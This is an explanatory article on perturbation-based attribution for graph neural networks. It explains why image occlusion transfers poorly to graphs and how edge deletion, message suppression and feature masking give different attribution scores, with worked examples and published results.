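# Perturbation-based feature attribution for graph neural networks, and why pixel-style occlusion does not carry over to graphs

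## Occlusion on images and message passing on graphs

Perturbation-based feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An analyst alters or removes one part of the input, runs the model again, and uses the change in the output to measure how much that part mattered. The simplest form requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. The best-known versions come from image classification, where the analyst removes a patch of pixels by painting over it.

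A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and computes a vector for each node from the vectors of its neighbours. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and other users sort the papers in a citation network by topic. Anyone relying on such a prediction may want to know which atoms or citations it depended on. Many methods for finding these follow the pattern of the image methods. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) already listed six perturbation methods for graphs.

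### Covering part of an image

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a picture or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". This method, called occlusion, scores a part of the image by subtracting the output with the part covered from the output with it visible, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives the patch a score of 0.7. Occlusion measures the output because the part that produces the strongest response inside the network may not be the part that most affects the classification. In a photograph of a car, the lettering produced the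 strongest response in the top convolutional layer, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

Covering one patch at a time can miss redundant parts, because when one is covered the other still supports the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which covers many parts at once. LIME divides the picture into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) and switches them on and off at random, greying out those that are off. It runs the classifier on every altered picture, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the on-off pattern. The fit minimises the sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by the altered picture's closeness to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and only a limited number of superpixels may have a nonzero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues noted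 that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the picture may have no faithful linear summary.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features. The effect for each set is the model's output with the feature added minus the output without it. The average is weighted so that every order of adding features counts equally. This rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 with no features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. B's value, calculated the same way,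 is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs with both features and with neither. Occlusion would give A 0.6 and B 0.4, which add up to 1.0. M features have 2 to the power M subsets, so in practice users sample them. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one replaces its hand-picked weighting of the samples with a particular formula and drops the penalty on complexity.

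All of these methods replace the removed part with a stand-in, called a baseline. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, as did Ribeiro and colleagues for images. Lundberg and Lee noted that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so they defined the output without a feature as the model's expected output given the remaining features. Their fastest approximation sets each missing feature to its average, which assumes that features are independent and the model is linear. Whichever baseline is used, the altered image is still a pixel grid of the same size, so the network can run on it as before.

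### A molecule as model input

Ethanol without its hydrogen atoms is a chain of two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom. As a graph, it has three nodes and two edges, and a GNN receives it as two tables. The node feature matrix X has one row per atom. If the only feature is the chemical element, the rows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first column is for carbon and the second for oxygen. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every atom, with a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond. Its rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

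Each bond appears in A twice, once in each direction, and each directed copy is called an arc. Many implementations work with arcs. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) turned every bond of a molecule into an incoming and an outgoing edge with the same label. An explanation of a prediction about ethanol may therefore contain two numbers if it scores bonds, or four if it scores arcs.

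In a node-level task, the model labels individual nodes in a graph. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links. Their model sorts the documents into seven classes after training on only 20 labelled examples per class. In a graph-level task, the model makes a prediction about the whole graph. Gilmer and colleagues predicted 13 properties, such as the energy needed to break a molecule apart, for molecules from a collection of about 134,000.

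### One layer of message passing

Most GNNs share a single mechanism, message passing, which each layer performs once. Every node starts with its row of X as its vector. In each layer it collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and combines the total with its own vector. Gilmer and colleagues wrote this in a form general enough to cover at least eight earlier models:

mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ), summed over the neighbours u of v

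new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, mᵥ)

Here hᵥ is the current vector of node v, eᵤᵥ holds any features of the edge (such as bond type), M is the function that produces a message, and U is the function that updates the node. Training sets the parameters of both M and U. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information moves in this computation, and with what weight, from what information moves. This distinction is useful for thinking about perturbation. The connections largely fix the routes, and the node vectors supply the content.

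Popular models differ mainly in how they weight each message. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), gives every neighbour a weight of one. It multiplies the node's own vector by 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, adds the neighbours' vectors, and passes the total through a small neural network. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it preserves counts, whereas an average cannot distinguish a node with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour from a node with two of each.

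Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message by the degrees of the sending and receiving nodes, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The model first connects each node to itself, so that the node's own vector is included in the sum, and counts that connection in the degree. The message from u to v then has the weight 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees of u and v, so a message between two nodes with many neighbours has less weight than one between two nodes with few.

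In both of these models, the weights don't depend on the contents of the node vectors. The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (*Graph Attention Networks*, 2017) computes its weights from those vectors. A learned function scores each neighbour's vector and the node's own. The layer exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights around any node sum to one. For instance, scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.9 become weights of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

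The table shows the difference for the middle carbon of ethanol. It lists the first-layer weights before any learned transformation, using ε = 0 for GIN and the scores just mentioned for GAT.

| Model | Weight on end carbon | Weight on itself | Weight on oxygen | Weighted sum (carbon, oxygen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| GCN | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.41 | (0.74, 0.41) |
| GAT | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) |

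Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a flaw in the GAT scoring function. The function adds one term that depends only on the receiving node to another that depends only on the sender, then applies an increasing function to the sum. The sender with the largest term therefore ranks highest for every receiver connected to it, and the receiver affects only how sharply the weights differ. Their replacement, GATv2, applies the nonlinearity before the final weighted sum, so receivers can rank the same neighbours differently. Its weights still sum to one over the neighbours. They tested both models on an artificial task in which each node in one group has to find its match in another. A GAT with a single set of attention weights could not fit even the training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy with 100 candidates.

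### Receptive field and readout

One layer moves information one step along the edges. After one layer, the vector for the end carbon of ethanol depends on that atom and the middle carbon. After two layers it also depends on the oxygen, whose features reached the middle carbon in the first layer and the end carbon in the second. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes that can influence its final vector, which in a message-passing network with L layers are those at most L hops away. For node-level predictions, some attributions are therefore known in advance. For example, changing the features of a document three citations away cannot change the output of a two-layer GCN. This limit does not apply to architectures with global attention, in which every node can exchange information with every other in one layer.

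A graph-level prediction also needs a readout, which turns the set of node vectors into a single vector for the graph. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so the readout must give the same result in any order, as a sum does. For ethanol's raw features, the sum is (1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), which is two carbons and one oxygen, while the mean is (0.67, 0.33), which loses the size of the molecule. Since the readout uses every node's vector, any atom can affect a graph-level prediction, however few layers the model has.

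### Attributions and how to grade them

Attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines occlusion for an edge as the model's output on the graph minus its output without that edge, just as one would for a patch of pixels. Suppose a model gives ethanol a 0.90 probability of being soluble in water, and 0.40 when the bond between the middle carbon and the oxygen is removed. The attribution of that bond is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

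Two methods often rank the same bonds differently, and real molecules seldom have a verified correct ranking to compare them with. Researchers therefore grade an explanation by perturbing the input again, this time removing or keeping groups of parts together. Yuan and colleagues give the standard definitions of these tests.

Deletion fidelity (Fid+) is the drop in the prediction when one removes the parts that the explanation ranks as most important. If the probability for ethanol falls from 0.90 to 0.30, deletion fidelity is 0.60, and higher is better. Sufficiency fidelity (Fid−) is the drop when one keeps only those parts. If they give 0.85 on their own, sufficiency fidelity is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and lower is better. Published figures are averages over many graphs, and some use the drop in accuracy instead of the drop in probability. Accuracy is a coarser measure because a probability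 can fall a long way without changing the predicted class.

Both scores depend on how much one removes, so Yuan and colleagues advise comparing methods at equal sparsity, the share of parts that the explanation leaves out. In their comparison at a sparsity of 0.7 on BBBP, a dataset of molecules, the best method had a deletion fidelity of 0.45, compared with 0.12 for parts picked at random. Its sufficiency fidelity was −0.02, so the model was on average slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the whole molecules. On a synthetic dataset in the same comparison, random picks reached a deletion fidelity of 0.49, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the random figure for the same data.

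The pair is still used to test whether the selected parts are necessary and sufficient for the prediction, for example in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). It also has known defects, which *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces to distribution shift, the difference between the altered graphs and the model's training graphs.

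### What takes the place of the grey patch?

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and both fidelity scores all use the model's output without some part of the input. For an image, this means the output after that part has been painted over with a chosen baseline colour. The ethanol calculation assumed that removing a bond was equally well defined, but left unspecified what the model computed after the removal. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) noted that an image is also a graph, a regular grid with features on its nodes, but that changing one pixel hardly alters a picture, while replacing one atom or bond produces a different molecule or an impossible one.

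Researchers still disagree about what perturbation methods on graphs should use in place of the grey patch that occludes part of an image. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common practice of shrinking messages towards zero and proposes random noise of matching size instead.

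## Why a graph has no obvious patch to cover

Occlusion on images relies on four properties of pixels. They sit on a fixed grid, so a square of a given size exists at every position in every picture. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so a square or a superpixel tends to cover something a person can name. All the information is in the pixel values, so overwriting the values removes it. Finally, the analyst can treat a value such as grey as meaning "nothing here". All four properties are weaker on a graph, and some are absent.

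### The four assumptions on a graph

Graph nodes are not arranged in a grid. They have no particular order and differ in their number of neighbours, so the nearest equivalent of a square patch is a node plus everything one hop away. In the Cora citation network, this patch contains about five documents on average, but it is far larger around a heavily cited paper than around one with a single link. A large score may therefore only reflect a large patch. Some image methods train a network to produce masks, which works because every picture can be resized to the same dimensions. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that graphs cannot be resized to have the same number of nodes and edges.

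Neighbouring nodes don't reliably form a meaningful group. A nitro group, which chemists associate with molecules that cause mutations, is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and to the rest of the molecule. The one-hop patch around either oxygen leaves out the other oxygen, and the patch around the nitrogen includes an atom outside the group.

Overwriting feature values also misses the information in a graph's connections. In 2019, in what they believed was the first work devoted to explaining graph networks, Baldassarre and Azizpour argued that the presence of a connection in an irregular graph is itself information. A heatmap over an image's pixels covers their local connections implicitly because the pixels lie on a regular grid. If a graph's edges carry no features, or all carry the same ones, the methods they tested assign no importance to the edges. Those methods trace gradients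 or contributions back through the network, but perturbing features has the same limitation, because an edge without features has no value to overwrite. Baldassarre and Azizpour proposed recovering the importance of connections from the intermediate steps of message passing.

Each pair of nodes has an entry in the adjacency matrix, which is 1 if an edge connects them and 0 if not, although some methods feed the model fractional entries. Changing a 1 to 0 gives the model a valid input, but one in which the two nodes are not connected. A grey patch on an image is supposed to mean that the content is unknown, and an adjacency matrix has no value for that. Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs*, treated the valid zero as an advantage, because their classifier accepts any graph on the same set of nodes and they could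 remove edges without choosing a substitute value. They also tried a "toggle" strategy, which deletes the edges of a pattern that are present and adds those that are missing, because a missing connection can also be evidence.

Node features do need a substitute value, and a sensible one may not exist. Baldassarre and Azizpour noted that graph features often mix continuous, binary and categorical values. For example, averaging the one-hot element codes of ethanol's two carbons and one oxygen gives (0.67, 0.33), which does not correspond to any element.

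The survey by Yuan and colleagues, written when few explanation methods for GNNs existed, gives a longer list of obstacles. Nodes and edges affect a prediction jointly, and image methods do not capture this interaction. When nodes have no labels, a score for a single node may mean little. In chemistry and neurobiology, function often depends on motifs, which are small patterns of connections that recur across networks. A prediction about one node depends on the walks (sequences of edges) along which messages reach it. Graphs are also harder to read than pictures, so judging an explanation that highlights atoms requires a chemist, while most people can judge one that highlights a dog's face.

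Hops define a neighbourhood around every node, so the survey overstates its case when it says that graphs contain no locality information. Graphs lack neighbourhoods of uniform size. Walks are no longer a gap, since *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) looks for the most relevant ones directly. The rest of the list still holds. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) repeated that an explanation has to consider node attributes and connections together, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes structure as a problem that images and text do not pose.

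### A correct classifier whose nodes all score zero

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset for testing explanations. Each of its 1,000 graphs is a random base graph with one of two five-node patterns attached, and the pattern determines the label. One pattern is a ring. The other is a "house", a square with a triangular roof, which is the same ring with one extra edge, the one shared by the square and the triangle.

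Every node has the same features. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version in which each node's vector is ten copies of 0.1. The GIN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* received only the number 1 at each node and still classified every test graph correctly. It could do this because a GIN layer adds each node's value to those of its neighbours. If ε = 0 and we ignore the link to the base graph, the first-layer sums are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 for the ring and 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 for the house, whose beam gives two nodes an extra neighbour.

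Suppose an analyst applies occlusion to this model with the average as the baseline. The average of a column of ones is 1, so replacing a node's feature with it changes neither the feature matrix X nor the adjacency matrix A. The model therefore returns the same output, say 0.98 for "house", and the node's score is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0.

The same happens for every node in every graph, and for any set of nodes covered together. LIME's altered copies would all be identical to the original, so its linear model would give every node a weight of zero. Every difference that SHAP averages would also be zero. Drawing replacement values at random from the data, as *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) does for node features, doesn't help either, because every draw is a 1.

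The zeros are correct because the feature values contribute nothing to the prediction compared with the average. But it would be a mistake to read them as scores for the nodes themselves and conclude that no part of the graph mattered. A baseline of 0 lowers the first-layer sum of each neighbour by one, as though that neighbour had lost an edge, so the scores begin to reflect the connections. Whether any node in this graph appears to matter therefore depends on the baseline.

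BA-2Motifs is an extreme case by design. Atoms in real molecules have informative features, so blanking those features hides some information, but not all of it. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, took pairs of molecules that share a substructure, choosing for each substructure the pair whose predicted solubilities differed most. They then zeroed the features of every atom outside the shared substructure. If zeroing hid those atoms completely, the model would make the same prediction for both molecules. For pairs in which the differing fragment had one attachment point, the gap between predictions fell only from 2.81 to 2.08. After masking, the two inputs differ only in the number and arrangement of the blanked atoms, so these must cause the remaining gap.

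Janisiów and colleagues preferred replacing the masked atoms with chemically plausible fragments from a database. This reduced the gap further, to 1.68, but produced valid molecules for only 88% of the pairs, and for only 53% of those where the fragment had several attachment points. They picked the pairs with the largest differences, so the gap for typical molecules is probably smaller under either method.

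### Choosing a unit

If overwriting features is not enough, the analyst has to remove something else, and the options measure different things. The table compares these options on a BA-2Motifs graph that contains a house motif.

| Unit | What its score measures | In a graph with a house |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The effect of a value, compared with the baseline | Zero everywhere if the baseline is the average |
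| Node | The effect of having this atom, document or person in the graph | Removing any of the five nodes breaks the house |
| Arc | The effect of passing information in one direction | The beam has two scores |
| Edge | The effect of a connection | Removing the beam leaves a ring, the pattern of the other class |
| Connected subgraph | The joint effect of a group of parts | The whole house can have a single score |

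Features are the right unit of attribution when the user wants to know what effect they have. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, studied how climate and land use affect interactions between plants and pollinators in France, so a highlighted subgraph would not have helped them. They relied mainly on gradients and passed over most perturbation methods, which score nodes or subgraphs and assume a classification task.

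A node's score is ambiguous until the analyst defines what removing the node means. *GraphSVX* (2021) considers replacing the node's features with random or expected values, but instead isolates the node from the rest of the graph. In the house graph, replacing a node's features with average values would give every node a score of zero, while isolating a node would break the pattern.

Published figures do not always distinguish arcs from edges. Luo and colleagues list 51,392 edges for their 1,000 graphs, or about 51 per graph. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) gives an average of 25.48 edges per graph for the same dataset, so Luo and colleagues evidently counted arcs.

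In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for selecting edges rather than nodes. Selecting a set of nodes also selects every edge between them. Selecting the five nodes of a house therefore always includes the beam, so only edge selection can pick out the ring without it. Lu and colleagues proved that edge selection can produce at least as many different connected subgraphs as node selection. They also proved that it is at least as "intuitive", but this result is weaker than it sounds, because they define intuitiveness as the share of an explanation's separate pieces that contain an edge, which is always 100% for edge selection. They did not base this definition on what people find easy to read.

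The argument for scoring units larger than a single node or edge is that nodes and edges interact. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle with it, so adding up separate edge scores cannot express the joint effect. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) also argued that one cannot convert node or edge scores directly into a score for the subgraph they form. Their method, SubgraphX, scores connected subgraphs because, they reasoned, people find disconnected nodes hard to understand.

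Requiring an explanation to be connected can rule out the right one, though. Lu and colleagues give the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with nitro groups on opposite sides. If the task is to detect nitro groups, the right explanation has two separate pieces. A connected subgraph must either miss one of them or include part of the ring.

Perotti and colleagues let the user supply the groups. To test this, they planted six patterns of ten edges each in random graphs and varied how strongly each pattern was associated with a class. The average score rose with the strength of the association, from 0.0009 for a control pattern to 0.0263 for the strongest. For the five informative patterns, the sign of the score alternated with the class, as expected. The method can only score patterns that someone has listed, so it suits a user with a hypothesis to check. It also requires each node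 to stand for the same thing in every graph, as a brain region does in a set of brain scans.

### Images have no neutral patch either

Dividing an image into superpixels is also a choice. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, wrote that such a choice "defines the question that the explanation answers". Segmentation software often follows edges in the picture, and its segments may not match anything a person would name.

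Sokol and Flach also found a close counterpart to the zeros on BA-2Motifs. LIME's standard software fills each superpixel with its average colour, which leaves an evenly coloured superpixel almost unchanged. Their classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. Covering all the superpixels but one with their average colours left the probability at 77%, while covering the same superpixels with black reduced it to 9%.

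Black is not a neutral filler either. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of photographs. This shifted a standard convolutional network's predictions towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They also ran LIME on this network with eight different filler colours, and the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

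Realistic fillers help, but they can also restore what the analyst meant to remove. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight colour fillers on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. It did when a generative model painted in a plausible background. In another photograph, the generative model used traces around the edge of the mask to paint three rose hips back in, and Lindl and colleagues had to widen the mask by a few pixels to remove them. The arrangement of the blanked atoms in the solubility test leaked information in a similar way. Graph researchers have also looked for better fillers. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) replaces suppressed messages with a vector learned for each layer.

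Choosing units and fillers is thus a problem for both kinds of data, though a somewhat worse one for graphs. The larger difference is in how the units are connected. Jain and colleagues avoided fillers by using vision transformers, which treat a picture as a set of patches and can run without some of them. These models mostly kept their original predictions even when large parts of the picture were missing. A vision transformer resembles a GNN on a graph in which every patch has an edge to every other, so the remaining patches can still exchange information directly. Most graphs are much sparser, so removing one node can disconnect others. For example, removing the middle carbon of ethanol cuts the end carbon off from the oxygen.

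## What removing an edge or a node does inside the model

Removing ethanol's middle carbon deletes the atom and its two bonds, and it disconnects the other two atoms. Testing just one of these effects requires a different operation. Several operations are called "removing" part of a graph, and they can give opposite results about whether that part raised or lowered the output.

### Three ways to remove a neighbour

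Suppose node v has three neighbours, a, b and c, which send it the messages 3, 6 and 9. The layer averages them, so v receives 6. How much did the edge from a contribute?

Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's connections. Node v now has two neighbours, and the average of 6 and 9 is 7.5. The edge's occlusion score is therefore 6 − 7.5 = −1.5.

Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph and sets its message to zero. Node v still averages three messages, so the result is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5, and the score is +1.

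Feature masking keeps all the edges and replaces a's feature with a baseline. If the baseline is the mean of the three values, 6, then v receives (6 + 6 + 9)/3 = 7, and the score is −1.

The signs differ because the comparisons differ. The message from a is below average, so v's value would be higher if a were not a neighbour or were a typical one. Suppression compares that message, 3, with 0, and a 3 gives a higher average than a 0. The table gives the scores for all three neighbours.

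| Operation | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Message suppression | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Feature masking, baseline 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Feature masking, baseline 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

An analyst who ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores would put a joint first after deletion and last after suppression.

Deletion and suppression give the same result if v adds its messages instead of averaging them. Both reduce the sum from 18 to 15, because adding zero doesn't change a sum. Feature masking with a baseline of 6 still gives a different result, since it raises the sum to 21.

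Suppression and feature masking with a baseline of zero give the same scores in the table, but this holds only for a single layer. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a GNN uses the graph at every layer, but the node features enter only at the start. Zeroing the features of ethanol's oxygen therefore removes its message only in the first layer. In that layer the oxygen receives a message from the middle carbon, and in the second layer it sends back a vector based on that message. Suppressing the bond's messages blocks this exchange in every layer. Schnake and colleagues therefore doubted that attributions to the initial features identify what a node contributes, since they may reflect only its role in the first layer.

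### Weights that change when an edge disappears

Few GNNs take a plain average of messages, but many give each message a weight that depends on the other edges. Suppose an analyst removes the bond between ethanol's middle carbon and its oxygen. The table shows what the middle carbon receives in the first layer, using the weights from the earlier comparison of the three models. The first number in each pair is for carbon and the second is for oxygen.

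| Model | Intact | After deletion | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| GCN | (0.74, 0.41) | (1.00, 0) | (0.74, 0) |
| GAT | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 0) | (0.50, 0) |

Both operations remove the oxygen's message, but in GCN and GAT, deletion also strengthens the carbon messages. In GCN, the middle carbon's degree falls from 3 to 2, counting its connection to itself. This raises the weight on the end carbon from 0.41 to 0.50 and the weight on the middle carbon itself from 0.33 to 0.50. In GAT, the weights must sum to one, so deletion shifts the oxygen's half to the carbon atoms. The bond's deletion score therefore combines the loss of one message with the strengthening of others.

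In GCN, the removal also changes messages to other atoms. The middle carbon's degree falls, so the weight on its message to the end carbon rises from 0.41 to 0.50, even though the bond between them is unchanged.

Users' software often determines which operation they apply. PyTorch Geometric is a common library for building GNNs, and its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* applies an edge mask by multiplying each finished message by its mask value. A value of zero therefore suppresses that message and leaves the weights on all the others unchanged. For node masks, the library's *explainer.py* multiplies the features by the mask, which is feature masking with a baseline of zero. In both cases the model still receives the complete list of edges.

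The library's fidelity scores use the same masks. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* describes deletion fidelity as the result of removing the explanation from the entire graph, but the code multiplies by one minus the mask. For an explanation made of edges, the score therefore measures the effect of suppressing messages, and fractional mask values suppress them only partly. For example, an edge with a mask value of 0.7 keeps 30% of its message.

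### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, worked out when this choice makes no difference. They proved that deletion and suppression give the same output if every layer of the model meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the result of combining the messages. A sum meets this condition. An average does not, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
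- The weight on a message does not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets this condition because all its weights are one. GCN does not, because its weights depend on degrees, and neither do GAT and GATv2, because their weights sum to one over the neighbours.

The result holds for every graph, every setting of the model's parameters and every set of removed arcs, provided that the readout uses only the final node vectors. The proof goes layer by layer. Neither operation changes the node features, so each node starts with the same vector in both cases. If each node's vector is the same in both cases before a layer, the remaining messages and their weights are the same too. The removed messages are absent in one case and zero in the other, but this difference has no effect under the first condition. Each node's vector is therefore still the same in both cases after the layer.

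A model can also break both conditions and still give equal outputs. Suppose a layer multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then takes the average. Its weights depend on the edges and its average is sensitive to zeros, but the two effects cancel because the layer effectively computes a sum. Di Mauro and colleagues did not use any of these contrived layers in their experiments.

For a layer that adds weighted messages, they also derived the size of the disagreement. In the first layer, what node v receives after deletion minus what it receives after suppression is

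Δᵥ = Σ [c′ᵤᵥ − cᵤᵥ] ψᵤᵥ, summed over the surviving arcs from u to v

Here ψᵤᵥ is the message from u to v, cᵤᵥ is its original weight, and c′ᵤᵥ is its weight after deletion. An average is a weighted sum that gives each of n messages the weight 1/n, so the formula covers the example with 3, 6 and 9. Deleting the edge from a raises the other two weights from 1/3 to 1/2. The gap is (1/2 − 1/3) × (6 + 9) = 2.5, the difference between 7.5 and 5.

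The message from a does not appear in this calculation. In the first layer, deletion and suppression differ only in how they affect the remaining messages. From the second layer on, the node vectors may also differ, so the formula no longer accounts for the whole difference.

One cannot predict the gap from how much the weights change, either. If two messages with values 1 and −1 each gain 2 in weight, the changes cancel and the gap is zero, but if a single message with value 1 gains only 1 in weight, the gap is 1.

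Di Mauro and colleagues then looked for gaps in untrained models. They tried every possible set of removals on a small irregular graph and recorded the largest difference in a logit, the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. The largest gap was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. They also tested GraphSAGE, which can either add or average the messages from a node's neighbours. With the same parameters, graph and removals, its largest gap was 0 when it added and 0.410 when it averaged. The gap therefore exists, but tests on models with random parameters cannot establish whether it matters in practice.

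### Building and testing a ranking

The choice of how to remove an edge arises twice, once when an explanation method perturbs the model to rank the edges and again when a fidelity test checks the ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking scores better when both steps use the same operation.

The ranking uses Integrated Gradients, a method that attributes a change in output to gradual changes in the input. Each arc gets a gate, a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The method opens all the gates together in small steps, measures how sensitive the output is to each gate at each step, and averages the measurements for each gate to score its arc. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all gates open and with all gates closed.

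In the structural version, the gate acts on the arc before the layer computes degrees or attention weights, so closing the gate also affects the other messages. In the message version, the gate multiplies the finished message. The two versions can rank the same arcs differently.

Each ranking then went through two tests, one with structural deletion and one with message suppression. Each test removed the top 10% of arcs, then the top 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded the fall in the logit of the originally predicted class. The deletion area is the area under the curve of this fall against the percentage of arcs removed, and it is larger when the top-ranked arcs matter more to the output.

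Di Mauro and colleagues ran this on 22 combinations of dataset and model type, drawn from nine graph-classification datasets (four synthetic and five real) and the models GIN, GCN and GATv2. For each combination they trained 40 models, ten at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. Nine combinations used GIN, for which the theory predicts no difference between the two tests. Of the other 13, they set aside two that used Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because those models did little better than always guessing the majority class. That left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

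The GIN models behaved as predicted. Their largest difference was below 0.00001, which is rounding error. In nine of the other 11 combinations, each ranking had the larger deletion area in the test that matched it. The table shows two of these nine and the two exceptions. A positive number means the matching ranking did better.

| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the message ranking when tested by suppression |
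|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, which of the two rankings wins thus depends on the test. On Synth-Dist, where the task is deciding whether two house patterns are close together or far apart, the message ranking won both tests. Its lead was much larger under suppression, so the choice of test still mattered. That was true in ten of the 11 combinations.

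BA-2Motifs was the only combination without a clear effect. The two leads added up to −0.263 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064. The sum differed with depth: it was +0.43 for models with two layers and −0.92 for models with four.

The BA-2Motifs result also depends on whether single arcs or whole edges are removed. The main experiment ranked and removed arcs separately, so it could block the message from one node to another while leaving the message in the opposite direction intact. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two arcs of each edge as one unit and added their scores, the sum for BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to +0.332. With whole edges, the matching ranking did better on both tests in all 11 combinations.

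Measuring the predicted probability instead of the logit also changed some results. On BA-2Motifs, the matching ranking then won both tests, even with separate arcs. On SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, the choice of test no longer had a clear effect. The unit and the output measure can therefore determine the result of a close comparison even when the operation stays the same.

The results were weaker for GNNExplainer, which learns a soft mask over the edges. Di Mauro and colleagues built one mask that acts on the graph structure and one that acts on the messages. Each did better in its matching test in only four of the 11 combinations. They also ran the message-based ranking through both tests. Its deletion area differed clearly between the tests in seven combinations. It was larger under suppression in five of them and under deletion in two.

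GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings, and in a separate pilot the rankings had not settled after 1,600 rounds of optimisation. The four-out-of-11 result therefore describes these particular runs and is weak evidence about the method in general.

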